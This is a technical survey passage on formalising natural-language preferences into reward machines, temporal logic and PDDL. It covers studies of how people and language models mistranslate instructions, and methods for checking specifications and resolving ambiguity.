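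Bowling and colleagues note that adding information to the state, as the three-state reward machine does, can resolve this counterexample. They don't conclude that such preferences are unreasonable.

Of the four basic axioms, completeness also excludes a person who can't compare two histories, and the axiom about lotteries excludes someone who won't accept any increase in the risk of an accident, however much time it saves. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop the axiom about lotteries and identify a condition under which a single reward can't represent the preferences and the designer needs two, compared in order of importance. They find that optimal policies then keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, which they don't under the more common method of maximising one reward subject to limits on others. Bowling and colleagues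 show that this more common method can violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether objectives that violate the axioms are reasonable. Many people would probably give up an axiom to keep a hard safety limit.

For preferences that satisfy the axioms, the hypothesis is true, but it gives a designer little help. If four different events are possible at each step, there are 1,048,576 histories of ten steps, and a reward that may depend on all of the past can need a separate number for each. It can then be as long as the full utility table. To shorten it, the designer has to decide which facts about the past matter, such as whether the car has been serviced since the last trip. A reward function cannot express that decision, because its states are fixed before she assigns the numbers. She can make the decision by hand when she chooses the states, or write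 a temporal formula and let a compiler work out what the agent has to remember.

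## Translating natural-language preferences into a formal language

A compiler can turn a temporal formula into a reward machine by fixed rules, but someone first has to translate a sentence into the formula, a step called formalisation. Brafman and Domshlak call the difficulty of this step an "information decoding problem" and distinguish it from the difficulty people often have in working out their own preferences. A flat-hunter who knows exactly what she wants and says so in clear English can still end up with a formula that means something else.

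### Five ambiguities

Anyone who formalises a general preference has to decide whether the attributes it doesn't mention stay fixed. The table shows five more choices, using sentences that someone looking for a flat might give to a program searching for her.

| What is unclear | Sentence | One formula | Another formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of a condition | "I want a balcony and a lift if it's on a high floor." | $\text{high} \rightarrow (\text{balcony} \land \text{lift})$ | $\text{balcony} \land (\text{high} \rightarrow \text{lift})$ |
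| "If" or "only if" | "Pay the deposit if the rent is under $1,500." | $\text{cheap} \rightarrow \text{pay}$ | $\text{pay} \rightarrow \text{cheap}$ |
| A vague word | "It should be near the station." | $\text{distance} \le 500$ m | $\text{distance} \le 1{,}000$ m |
| Priority or strength | "Quiet matters more than rent or location." | $\text{quiet} \triangleright \text{noisy} \parallel \emptyset$ | $3\,\text{quiet} + 2\,\text{cheap} + 2\,\text{central}$ |
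| A word with no attribute | "I want a safe street." | $\text{street lighting} = \text{yes}$ | $\text{burglaries} < 10$ |

The two balcony formulas give different results for a ground-floor flat without a balcony. The flat is acceptable if the condition applies to the whole sentence, but not if it applies only to the lift.

With $\text{cheap} \rightarrow \text{pay}$, the program must pay the deposit on a cheap flat, but it may also pay the deposit on a flat that rents for $3,000 a month. With $\text{pay} \rightarrow \text{cheap}$, it never pays for an expensive flat, but it may never pay for a cheap one either. She probably wants both formulas, although she said only "if".

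The vague word "near" is a different problem, because there may be no fact for the translator to discover. She could say at once whether she wants a balcony on the ground floor, but she would have to make up the distance at which a flat stops being near the station. Any threshold also creates a jump, say between 500 and 501 metres, that the word "near" doesn't have. Subtracting points for every metre avoids the jump, but then somebody has to choose the rate.

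The formula $\text{quiet} \triangleright \text{noisy} \parallel \emptyset$ ranks every quiet flat above every noisy one, with nothing held fixed. It therefore ranks a quiet, expensive flat in the suburbs above a noisy, cheap one in the centre. The weighted sum ranks the noisy flat higher, by 4 points to 3.

If the database records only lighting and burglaries, no formula can express "safe". Either attribute might be a fair substitute, but the user asked for neither. A translator can correct a bad threshold by changing a number, but someone has to change the system to add a missing attribute. Until then, an accurate translator would report that the vocabulary can't express the request.

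### Stay out of the kitchen until it is clean

Suppose someone gives this instruction to a household robot. Let *out* mean that the robot is outside the kitchen, and *clean* that the kitchen is clean. Strong until gives $\textit{out}\ \mathsf{U}\ \textit{clean}$, which requires the kitchen to become clean at some point. Weak until also allows the robot to stay out for ever:

$$(\textit{out}\ \mathsf{U}\ \textit{clean}) \lor \text{always } \textit{out}.$$

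| What happens | Strong until | Weak until |
|---|---|---|
| Someone cleans the kitchen and the robot waits for it | true | true |
| Someone cleans the kitchen but the robot goes in earlier | false | false |
| Nobody ever cleans the kitchen and the robot stays out | false | true |
| Nobody ever cleans the kitchen and the robot goes in | false | false |

The readings differ only when nobody ever cleans the kitchen and the robot waits outside. Under strong until, that robot has broken the rule no matter how long it waits.

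The choice between strong and weak until affects what the robot does. If it maximises its chance of making the formula true, it will wait under either reading as long as somebody might still clean the kitchen. Once it learns that the cleaner has left for good, waiting and walking in have the same value under strong until, so the rule no longer keeps it out. A planner that has to satisfy the strong formula will then find no plan and may abandon its other tasks as well. Strong until, unlike weak until, also gives the robot a reason to get the kitchen cleaned, for example by phoning the cleaner every morning.

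Weak until is the better translation of "stay out of the kitchen until it's clean", because the speaker seems to want the robot kept out, not the kitchen cleaned. But "keep looking until you find my keys" calls for strong until, since the point of looking is to find the keys. Both sentences use the word "until", so the translator can choose the right operator only by considering their purpose.

Both formulas also stop constraining the robot once the kitchen has been clean for a moment. If the speaker meant a standing rule, the right formula is "always, if the kitchen is dirty, the robot is out".

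### Deliver parcels, but above all do not wake the baby

A delivery robot can take a direct route past the nursery, deliver 10 parcels and wake the baby, or take a longer route, deliver 4 and let the baby sleep. If a parcel is worth 1 point and a waking costs 5, the utility is

$$u = \text{parcels} - 5 \times \text{wakings}.$$

The direct route scores $10 - 5 = 5$ and the long route scores 4, so the robot takes the direct route and wakes the baby. Under strict priority, the robot compares wakings first and considers parcels only to break a tie, so it takes the long route and delivers 4 parcels.

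The weight of 5 was too low to express "above all". Any weight above 6 makes the robot take the long route. If it never carries more than 10 parcels, any weight above 10 ranks all outcomes that are certain exactly as strict priority does, because even ten parcels can't outweigh one waking.

The two still differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the direct route has a 1 per cent chance of waking the baby. With a weight of 11, its expected score is $10 - 0.11 = 9.89$, and the robot takes it. The weight would have to exceed 600 for the robot to prefer the long route. A robot that gives strict priority to lowering the chance of a waking takes the long route however small that chance is on the direct one. If every route carries even a tiny risk, it delivers nothing.

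Few parents would want that. "Above all" probably means a large but finite weight, which the sentence doesn't specify. Strict priority needs no number, so it is easier to write down, but that is a poor reason to choose it.

### What a richer language adds

A language whose only temporal operators are "always" and "eventually" can't express either reading of the kitchen instruction. Its nearest safe formula, "always out", bans the robot from the kitchen permanently. Adding "until" makes it possible to write the correct formula, but also well-formed formulas that are wrong. One example uses strong until where the speaker meant weak until. Another is "(always out) until clean", which bans the robot permanently if the kitchen is dirty at the start, even if someone cleans it later.

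The number of possible wrong formulas grows quickly with the number of connectives. A sentence with three two-place connectives has five possible bracketings. If the translator must also choose each connective from strong until, weak until and a related operator called release, there are $5 \times 3^3 = 135$ candidates. Some of these are equivalent, but a program that checks only grammar will accept them all.

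A richer language should let a translator write a formula closer to the original sentence, but it should also give her more ways to get the formula wrong. How often people and machines make such mistakes is an empirical question.

### How people misread temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after a research talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing temporal logic, and neither he nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the subject, noticed it.

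The study had four rounds. In 2020, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote and answered questions for one another. The questions that produced the most misconceptions were reused with 57 students and 29 researchers, most of the researchers being in formal methods, in two separate rounds in 2021, and with 11 students in 2022, who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated English into formulas, translated formulas into English, and judged whether a formula was true of a given sequence of states. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

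| Share of wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| A formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

Writing a formula was about twice as error-prone as reading one, which is unfortunate for anyone who wants to specify preferences.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always", which English speakers usually leave implied. In temporal logic, "red" on its own means only that the light is red now, so it is true even if the light goes off a moment later and never comes back on.

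When participants judged sequences of states, 82 answers revealed a misconception. In 40 of these, participants confused strong until with weak until. In another 11, they assumed that whatever holds before "until" must stop holding afterwards. On that reading, the robot would have to go into the kitchen as soon as it was clean.

Some wrong answers were reasonable. For "Blue will turn on", Greenman and colleagues expected a formula meaning that blue is on now or later. Some students wrote that blue is off now and on later, which is arguably closer to the meaning of "turn on". Such answers made up 18 of the roughly 134 wrong formulas in the 2021 student round, but only one appeared in the next round, after the researchers reworded the questions.

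These percentages don't measure how often people make mistakes in ordinary work. The questions were chosen because they caused trouble, the students all came from one course at one university, and each researcher wrote only two formulas. On the other hand, the sentences were short and described only three lights, so real instructions may be harder to translate.

Experts' answer keys can also contain errors. Greenman and colleagues call the formula "(always red) until not red", which they report students often wrote, unsatisfiable. But by the usual definition of "until", it is true whenever the red light is off at the start.

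### Language models as translators

The 2023 tool nl2spec used a language model to pair each fragment of a sentence with a fragment of a formula, so that a user could correct one pair without rewriting the whole formula. Later studies have mostly tested how well a model translates without a user's corrections.

To study translation into temporal logic, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems (*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*). Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) chose 15 requirements from industrial and university software documents and gave each to six models five times (*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*). Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained their own translator on a corpus of 218,871 pairs of sentences and formulas and held back a tenth of it for a much larger test (*NeuroNL2LTL*).

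Translating instructions to several agents requires a logic that can state what an agent or a team can guarantee, whatever the others do. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 examples for such a logic in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 planning goals from employees of their company. People who had never used PDDL wrote more than half of these goals.

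| Study | Translator | Test | Right | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o | 112 requirements | 44% | same meaning as a reference formula |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and three others | 15 requirements | 63–83% at the first attempt | the authors' judgement of the meaning |
| Quansah and Bonnah | their own system | about 21,900 sentences | 28% | proof of equivalence to a reference formula |
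| Aruta and colleagues | GPT-5.4, with examples | 218 sentences | 86% | another language model's verdict |
| Balyo and colleagues | two models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | 90 goals | 92–96% | expert review, or a refusal if no formula was possible |

Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores are probably too low for current ones. The scores also can't be used to rank the target languages by difficulty. Quansah and Bonnah's formulas nest up to 22 levels deep, far deeper than most people's preferences would require, and their system has to use the proposition names supplied with each sentence. GPT-4o scored only 15 per cent on the same test, often failing because it used names that weren't on the list.

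Results for PDDL vary just as widely. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of outputs on the Planetarium benchmark had the correct meaning, but cautions that figures from different benchmarks and protocols can't be compared. On Planetarium a model writes the entire planning problem, whereas Balyo and colleagues supplied the objects and asked the model only for the goal.

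The English in a benchmark also affects how hard the task is. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) generates its sentences from the PDDL files with fixed templates. This guarantees that each sentence has a matching formula, but it also removes most of the ambiguity that makes formalisation hard. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and Simon, 2025) reports nearly perfect scores on existing temporal-logic benchmarks, but these tested the logical structure and not whether a system could connect the propositions to a new environment.

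### Who decides what is right

The least demanding test is whether a program can parse the formula. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) also tests whether a planner can solve the resulting problem and, separately, whether the problem matches the reference. A planner can solve the wrong problem, so of these three tests, only the comparison with the reference checks the meaning.

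Exact string matching is too strict a test of whether a formula is translated correctly. When Aruta and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 no examples, 21 per cent of its formulas matched the reference exactly, but 69 per cent were right by their main measure. They therefore had six language models judge the formulas that didn't match, and checked the judges against two human experts on 598 formulas. The best judge, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed with the experts 82 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed only 57 per cent of the time, mostly because it rejected harmless name changes, such as *patient_discharged* for *discharged*. GPT-5.4 scored its own translations, made with examples in the prompt, at 63 per cent, while Llama scored the same translations at 86 per cent.

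Even the reference can be wrong. One of Ma and colleagues' requirements tells a navigation system to average the angles from two modules unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o's formula was

$$\text{always}\,\big((\text{dual} \land \neg\text{single} \land \neg\text{GPS}) \rightarrow \text{average}\big).$$

Ma and colleagues count this as a failure. Their reference is

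$$\text{always}\,\big(\text{dual} \rightarrow (\text{average}\ \mathsf{U}\ (\text{single} \lor \text{GPS}))\big).$$

The reference formula uses strong until, so it is false if both modules work for the whole flight and GPS never returns, even though the system has then done exactly what the requirement says. "Unless" normally means weak until. GPT-4o's formula is equivalent to the version with weak until as long as both modules stay active until one of the two events occurs, so in this case the formula marked as an error seems better than the reference formula.

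### Well formed and wrong

Syntax is no longer the main obstacle for large models. Of the 137 faults Newcomb and Ochoa recorded in wrong formulas, two were syntax errors. Balyo and colleagues found one invalid formula in 540 responses. Small models make more syntax errors, but a program can prevent most of them by ruling out any next symbol that would break the grammar. In *LTLGuard* (2026), such constraints, together with relevant examples, raised one small model's share of valid formulas from 10 to 93 per cent, but its share with the right meaning rose only from 7 to 39 per cent.

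Quansah and Bonnah's system shows the same gap, with 94 per cent of its output well formed and 28 per cent correct. They examined 100 wrong formulas that were neither contradictory nor trivially true. In 41, the system misplaced the scope of an operator, for example by writing $(p\ \mathsf{U}\ q) \rightarrow r$ instead of $p\ \mathsf{U}\ (q \rightarrow r)$. In 28, it used the wrong temporal operator, most often by confusing until, weak until and release. Another 17 had wrong, missing or invented propositions, and 9 failed to connect the propositions properly to the domain.

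Newcomb and Ochoa's models had more trouble with completeness. The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. For example, one requirement lets only the user who started a call talk, while the others can only listen. The models often formalised only the rule for the caller or only the rule for the listeners, and just 27 per cent of first attempts were right.

They did worst on a rule that permits manual override except during two special conditions, called EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini wrote

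$$\text{always}\,\big((\text{automatic} \land \neg\text{EMCON} \land \neg\text{HERO}) \rightarrow \text{next override}\big),$$

where "override" means that the system permits it. This says that override is available if neither condition is active. It doesn't say "only if", so a system that also permits override during EMCON satisfies the formula. Across the six models, 17 per cent of attempts were right. A reader could easily approve the formula, because every word of the requirement seems to be in it.

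### Sentences with several right answers, or none

Aruta and colleagues' dataset includes the sentence "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." Write $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle$ for "the agents in $A$ can guarantee, whatever the others do". For two rovers, the sentence can mean that each is able to keep itself safe,

$$\langle\langle R_1 \rangle\rangle\, \text{always}\, \neg h_1 \;\land\; \langle\langle R_2 \rangle\rangle\, \text{always}\, \neg h_2,$$

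where $h_1$ and $h_2$ mean that the first or second rover is in a hazardous area. It can also mean that they are able to stay safe as a team,

$$\langle\langle R_1, R_2 \rangle\rangle\, \text{always}\, \neg (h_1 \lor h_2).$$

If the rovers work in a narrow tunnel and can push each other, they may be able to stay safe by cooperating, even though neither can guarantee safety alone.

A translation of a sentence with two readings counts as right only if it includes a formula for each. GPT-5.4 correctly translated 68 per cent of the 31 test sentences of this type, while the leading systems got between 85 and 88 per cent of the other sentences right. The usual error was to give only one reading or to merge the two. With so few sentences, the 68 per cent could be off by about 17 points, but every system did worse on these sentences than on the others.

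Two formulas may not be enough, because the paper's linguistic appendix gives a different pair of readings for the rover sentence, depending on whether each rover can avoid some area of its own or all of them can avoid the same one. A user who receives two correct formulas still has to choose between them, because the rovers need a single objective.

Some requests have no correct formula in the available vocabulary. Balyo and colleagues designed half of their 90 goals this way, and the correct response was to say that the goal couldn't be expressed. With early versions of their prompt, models often wrote a goal anyway. After the researchers listed possible reasons for refusing, the six models still wrote a goal in 18 of 270 such cases, which made up more than half of all their errors. These errors are particularly awkward because the planner then pursues something the user never asked for.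 The test was also lenient in that it counted any refusal as correct without checking the explanation.

### From English to reward code

Language models also write reward functions, usually as Python programs. Text2Reward and Eureka are two influential early systems. According to *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Text2Reward has a model revise the code until it runs, trains an agent on it, and lets people without programming skills comment on the agent's behavior. Eureka adds an evolutionary search, in which a model writes several candidate rewards and improves the most successful. The survey finds that methods of this kind match or beat rewards designed by experts. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such systems treat a complex task as a whole, which complicates the code and often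 requires a lot of human feedback or searching. Its method splits the task into short subtasks.

Reward code is harder to evaluate than a temporal formula because there is rarely a reference solution to compare it with. The method in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) runs the code and checks that the output has the right type and shape. These checks catch faulty programs but not misunderstandings of what the user wants. Training an agent with the code shows whether the agent completes the task, but it may do so in a way the user doesn't prefer.

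*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) deals with preferences about how an agent does its task. In one example, a robot moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink, and the user wants it to alternate between the two and to avoid a stool when going to pick up or put down an egg. Models often wrote code with syntax errors or nonexistent variables, so the system generates several candidates and filters out the invalid ones. But valid code still has to record the last object to reward alternation and set a distance for "avoid", and this filter would accept either ten centimetres or a metre because both programs run.

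*Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) tries to reduce such ambiguity by having the language model write explicit success and failure conditions alongside the reward. These conditions are short enough for the user to read, but the model may make the same mistake about the task in both the conditions and the reward.

### Does a richer language cause more mistakes?

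The evidence supports both effects, but not as a simple rule that more operators mean more errors.

In Balyo and colleagues' test, PDDL was too limited to express the 18 invented goals, and the models wrote unsuitable formulas for them. The models did very well on the goals that PDDL could express. These goals are mostly lists of conditions joined by "and", which leaves few chances to get scope wrong. The models also wrote fewer wrong goals after the prompt told them to keep formulas simple and avoid quantifiers, which in effect made the language smaller.

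Translating into temporal logic allows errors that are impossible in a smaller language without temporal operators, such as confusing "until" with "weak until" or omitting "always". Scope and operator errors account for 69 of the 100 wrong formulas in Quansah and Bonnah's sample.

However, the models' accuracy in Newcomb and Ochoa's results doesn't follow the complexity of the formula. The models were right every time on a requirement rated hard, which needs an "until" with several stopping conditions, but they nearly always failed on the override rule, which was rated medium. A rich language is easy to use when the sentence already has the formula's structure. The hard requirement describes its steps in the same order as the formula, while half the override rule's meaning is expressed only by the word "except".

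Notation also matters, even when expressive power stays the same. Quansah and Bonnah's system first writes an intermediate language with phrases like "always" and "weakly until", and a program then converts each expression into exactly one temporal formula. The intermediate language therefore allows just as many wrong formulas as temporal logic. Yet accuracy fell from 28 to 17 per cent when the system wrote temporal logic directly. Losing the grammar constraints, which depend on the intermediate language, may explain a small part of the fall, but removing those alone lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. Greenman and colleagues saw something similar in people. Their students misunderstood an operator named "after" and seemed to do better once it was renamed "next_state".

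None of these studies compared translations of the same sentences into a smaller and a larger language, which would be the direct test. A designer can reasonably add an operator when users' sentences require it, but should name it carefully and expect some users to misuse it.

### Leaving the instruction in English

A designer can also skip the formal translation and give the original sentence to a language model that decides what to do. AI developers partly rely on this approach when they publish principles in ordinary English for their models to follow, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec.

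The main advantage of leaving preferences in natural language is that nobody has to settle every ambiguity in advance. A model can interpret "near the station" as one distance for someone with heavy luggage and another for a cyclist. It can infer that an instruction to be quiet for a sleeping baby no longer matters much if the baby is already awake or the house is on fire. It can also work with words like "safe" or "considerate" that have no column in a database. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues more generally that language expresses concepts directly, that models have already learned a good deal about physics and social norms, and that the same description can apply in a warehouse or a kitchen.

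In that paper's proposal, a model still translates the description into reward code, so the paper argues for English as the language people write, not necessarily as the form the agent acts on. The paper's example is that robots "should work together efficiently without collisions", and it calls this description more expressive than any scalar function. But the description leaves out how much delay is worth accepting to make a collision less likely, which a number would specify. The baby's case has the same gap.

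If an instruction stays in English, the model has to resolve its ambiguity again at every decision. Newcomb and Ochoa's results suggest that it won't always do so in the same way. Their Llama model was right in 69 per cent of single attempts, yet it translated 14 of the 15 requirements correctly at least once in five attempts, so it got the same sentence right in one session and wrong in another. An agent like this might deliver 4 parcels on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, and its choices might not fit any preference order. Translating the instruction into a formula resolves the ambiguity once, and other people can inspect the choice. A planner or a model checker can also work out what the formula implies before the agent acts, which it can't do with an English sentence.

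People and models can mistranslate an instruction they understand, though, so error rates in translation don't directly measure understanding. The students in Greenman and colleagues' study wrote wrong formulas for nearly half the sentences, but they could presumably have operated the lights as instructed. A model that leaves the listeners out of its formula might still run the call correctly. To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would have to test how well the same models translate and follow the same instructions.

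The choice can also differ between parts of the instruction. A language model could rate each street's safety from whatever information it can find, while a formula gives safety priority over rent. The flat-hunter would still depend on the model's ratings, but she would know that the program can't trade safety for a lower rent.

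## Checking a specification and acting while its meaning is uncertain

Once a person's preferences are written in a formal language, a program can test them before acting on them. It should check for contradictions first, because that takes none of the person's time. After that, it has to limit the comparisons and questions it puts to the person to those that could change what it does.

### Finding a contradiction

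The car buyer's five conditional statements pass the consistency test of Bienvenu and colleagues, because no chain of comparisons leads from a car back to itself. Suppose she then sees two cars side by side and adds that she prefers t8, the white SUV with a dark interior, to t2, the red minivan with a dark interior. Her statements now imply

$$t8 \succ t2 \succ t4 \succ t8.$$

She stated that t8 beats t2. "In minivans, I prefer red to white" implies that t2 beats t4, and "I prefer minivans to SUVs" implies that t4 beats t8.

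To isolate the conflict, the program removes one statement at a time and tests the rest. If the rest are still inconsistent, it leaves that statement out; otherwise it puts the statement back. This removes her remarks about SUV colours and interiors and leaves the new comparison and the two statements that together contradict it. Any two of these three are consistent, so a program that only checked pairs of statements would have missed the problem. The search takes one consistency test per statement and finds one conflict at a time, so the program has to repeat it after she makes a correction.

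The program shouldn't decide which statement to drop, because she may not want to drop any of them. If she limits "red over white in minivans" to bright interiors, t2 no longer has to rank above t4 and the contradiction disappears.

How long each test takes depends mainly on how much the statements hold fixed. If they hold nothing fixed, the program can link whole statements, drawing an arrow from one to another whenever some outcome could be on the worse side of the first and the better side of the second. A loop of arrows that includes a strict statement is a contradiction. Fifty statements have at most 2,500 arrows, however many cars there are, and each arrow is quick to check if the two sides being compared are plain lists of attribute values. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that the test is co-NP-complete when the sides can be arbitrary formulas, so probably no method is fast in every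 case.

A statement that holds $k$ yes-or-no formulas fixed can be split into $2^k$ statements that hold nothing fixed, which means four statements when $k$ is 2 and 524,288 when $k$ is 19. A designer can therefore keep the test fast by limiting how many formulas each statement holds fixed. But an "other things being equal" statement holds nearly everything fixed, and without such a limit the test is PSPACE-complete.

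Passing the consistency test is weak evidence that a specification is right. If a translator swapped "better" and "worse" in every statement, the result would be just as consistent as the original.

### Showing the person what follows

A swapped preference is easy to spot in an example, so the program should next derive comparisons that the buyer never stated and ask whether she agrees. Her original five statements rank 27 pairs of cars, and she is least likely to have thought about the 15 rankings that follow only by transitivity.

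One of them is t2 over t8. If she rejects it, the program can show her the steps that led to it, t2 over t4 and t4 over t8, and ask which is wrong. Her answer shows which statement was too general. This is a practical advantage of keeping the original statements, since a value function gives only a total, with no steps to inspect.

When there are many attributes, she can't approve every comparison, so the program has to select some. The best are pairs near the top of the ranking and pairs that reveal a priority she didn't state. She also needs to be able to reply with more than yes or no. Brafman and Domshlak list critiques among the statements to expect from users, such as wanting a similar car "but without the sunroof". A critique rejects an option and also gives the program a new preference.

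### A question that separates two readings

Approval is less useful when two readings agree on every example the person sees. The program then needs an example on which they disagree.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a way to find a finite sequence of events that satisfies one of two temporal formulas but not the other. The program first checks sequences up to a fixed length, shortest first, and stops when it finds one. If it finds none, it can translate each formula into a state machine and combine the two into a third machine, which accepts the sequences that exactly one of them accepts. If the third machine accepts nothing, the formulas mean the same thing and no question can distinguish them.

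For the instruction to stay out of the kitchen until it is clean, the search finds sequences that end with the robot still waiting outside a dirty kitchen, which only weak until allows. The shortest lasts a single moment, so a question about it would be confusing. A better question is, "If nobody ever cleans the kitchen and the robot stays out, has it done what you wanted?"

The search can also leave out sequences that are impossible in the robot's environment. If a cleaner is certain to come before the sequence ends, the two formulas give the same result for every sequence that can occur there, so there is no need to ask the speaker which one they meant.

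Either answer she gives rules out one of the two formulas. With 135 candidate formulas for a sentence, she would need to give at most 134 answers. Eight would be enough if each question ruled out about half of the remaining candidates, so a program with many candidates should take all of them into account when choosing its examples.

A translator can help by keeping several readings instead of returning one. The system in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) does this for a temporal logic with time limits. For the sentence "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A," it assigns a probability of 68 per cent to the reading on which the robot must avoid A only if it relies on reaching C, and 32 per cent to the reading on which it must avoid A in any case. The two readings differ only if the robot reaches B and also enters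 A within the ten seconds, so one question about that case is enough to settle which one is meant.

For the ambiguous sentences the paper describes in detail, the candidates include the readings the researchers identified by hand. This is evidence that the right reading is on the list, but it doesn't show that the percentages are accurate. If A is dangerous, a 32 per cent chance that the speaker wanted the robot to avoid it is a good reason for the robot to ask her what she meant.

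Questions about preferences between outcomes need more care, because a reading can leave a pair unranked. Suppose the program doesn't know whether "minivans over SUVs" covers all 16 pairs of cars or just the four matching ones. If it asks the buyer to choose between t1, her favourite minivan, and t6, her least favourite SUV, she will choose t1 on either reading, so her answer won't distinguish them. The program would learn more by asking about t3, her least favourite minivan, and t8, her favourite SUV. If she prefers t3, every minivan beats every SUV. If she prefers t8, the 16-pair reading is false.

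The person may still answer incorrectly. Judging whether a robot behaved acceptably should be easier than reading a formula, but a careless mistake permanently rules out the correct interpretation. Before a high-stakes action, the program should ask again with a different example.

### When nobody can answer

If the program has to act when the person can't be reached, it can look for an action that is acceptable on every remaining reading. The robot that should reach B or C satisfies both formulas if it reaches either place in time without entering A. If the detour is short, the robot loses almost nothing by satisfying both.

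Often no option is best on every reading of a specification. Suppose a flat-hunter asks for a central flat, and her agent must reserve one of three before she lands. "Central" could mean close to the old town or close to her office. An option's regret on a reading is how much less utility it gives than the best option on that reading. The minimax regret rule, which goes back to Leonard Savage in 1951, chooses the option whose greatest regret across the readings is smallest.

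| Flat | Utility if she meant the old town | Utility if she meant the office | Regrets | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the old town | 10 | 0 | 0 and 10 | 10 |
| In between | 8 | 7 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| Next to the office | 0 | 10 | 10 and 0 | 10 |

The agent reserves the flat in between. She loses at most 3 points with it on either reading, though it isn't the best flat on either one.

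The calculation assumes that a point is worth the same on both readings. If the office utilities were multiplied by ten, to 0, 70 and 100, the greatest regrets would be 100, 30 and 10, and the agent would reserve the flat next to the office. Her preferences if she meant the office would be the same, but that reading would count for more against the other one. The agent would choose the flat in between as long as the multiplier was between one fifth and ten thirds. The table gives the best option 10 and the worst 0 on each reading, which assumes that a mistake would matter equally whichever she meant. That seems fair for two ideas of "central", but not if one reading concerned her safety and the other her taste in wallpaper.

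If the agent has probabilities for the readings, it can instead maximise expected utility, which also requires a common utility scale across the readings. Here the two rules agree whenever the probability of the old-town reading is between about 27 and 78 per cent, because the flat in between then has the highest expected utility.

Another oddity of minimax regret is that the choice between two options can depend on a third that the agent doesn't choose. If a new flat is added that is worth −5 points on the old-town reading and 20 on the office reading, the greatest regret of the flat in between rises to 13. The greatest regret is still 10 for the flat next to the office and is 15 for the new flat, so the agent now reserves the flat next to the office.

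### Committing to as little as possible

Choosing between readings of a statement requires a short list of them. Domshlak and Joachims (2012), in *Unstructuring User Preferences*, avoid the list by giving each statement a very weak meaning and then choosing one utility function that fits. Unlike methods that compile preference networks into value functions, theirs doesn't require information about which attributes depend on which.

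They describe each outcome by every combination of attribute values it has. The car t1 has seven: minivan, red, bright, red minivan, bright minivan, red with bright, and all three together. The eight cars have 26 distinct combinations in total. Each combination has a weight, and a car's utility is the sum of the weights of its combinations. Every preference order over the cars has a utility function of this form because, in the worst case, each car's full description can have a weight equal to the car's utility, with all other weights set to zero.

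A statement becomes a linear constraint on the combinations of the values it mentions. "Minivans over SUVs" gives

$$w_{\text{minivan}} > w_{\text{SUV}},$$

and "in minivans, red over white" gives

$$w_{\text{minivan}} + w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{red minivan}} > w_{\text{minivan}} + w_{\text{white}} + w_{\text{white minivan}}.$$

If one side of a comparison can be true in several ways, each way gets its own constraint. Domshlak and Joachims give the example that being powerful or fast matters more than not having had an accident. A car can be powerful, fast or both, so this gives three constraints.

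Many sets of weights satisfy the constraints. The program requires each inequality to hold by at least 1 and chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares, so a combination stays at 0 unless the statements give a reason to move it. Suppose the buyer says only that she prefers minivans to SUVs, red to white in minivans, and white to red in SUVs. The solution is

- minivan 0.5 and SUV −0.5;
- red minivan 0.5 and white minivan −0.5;
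- white SUV 0.5 and red SUV −0.5.

Red minivans then score 1, white minivans and white SUVs 0, and red SUVs −1. White minivans and white SUVs tie even though she said she prefers minivans, because the constraint compares the values "minivan" and "SUV" by themselves and doesn't require each minivan to beat the matching SUV. For the same reason, her later preference for t8 over t2 is consistent with this reading. The method is therefore very tolerant of exceptions, but a user who meant "other things being equal" may not get that reading. Showing her the tie would reveal the difference between the two readings.

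With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are 3,486,784,400 combinations, far too many to list. The program avoids listing them by solving an equivalent form of the optimisation problem that uses only a measure of overlap between two descriptions, called a kernel. The basic overlap is the number of combinations that two outcomes share. If they agree on $s$ attributes, they share $2^s - 1$ combinations, so the program only needs to count the attributes on which they agree. Two flats that agree on 12 attributes share 4,095 combinations. Domshlak and Joachims's kernel is a weighted version of this count, which favours small combinations and hence more general explanations of what the user said. Computing time grows linearly with the number of attributes and polynomially with the number of constraints, and the finished function stores one number per constraint instead of billions of weights. A statement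 with many "or" clauses can still produce a huge number of constraints, though Domshlak and Joachims expect people to make few such statements.

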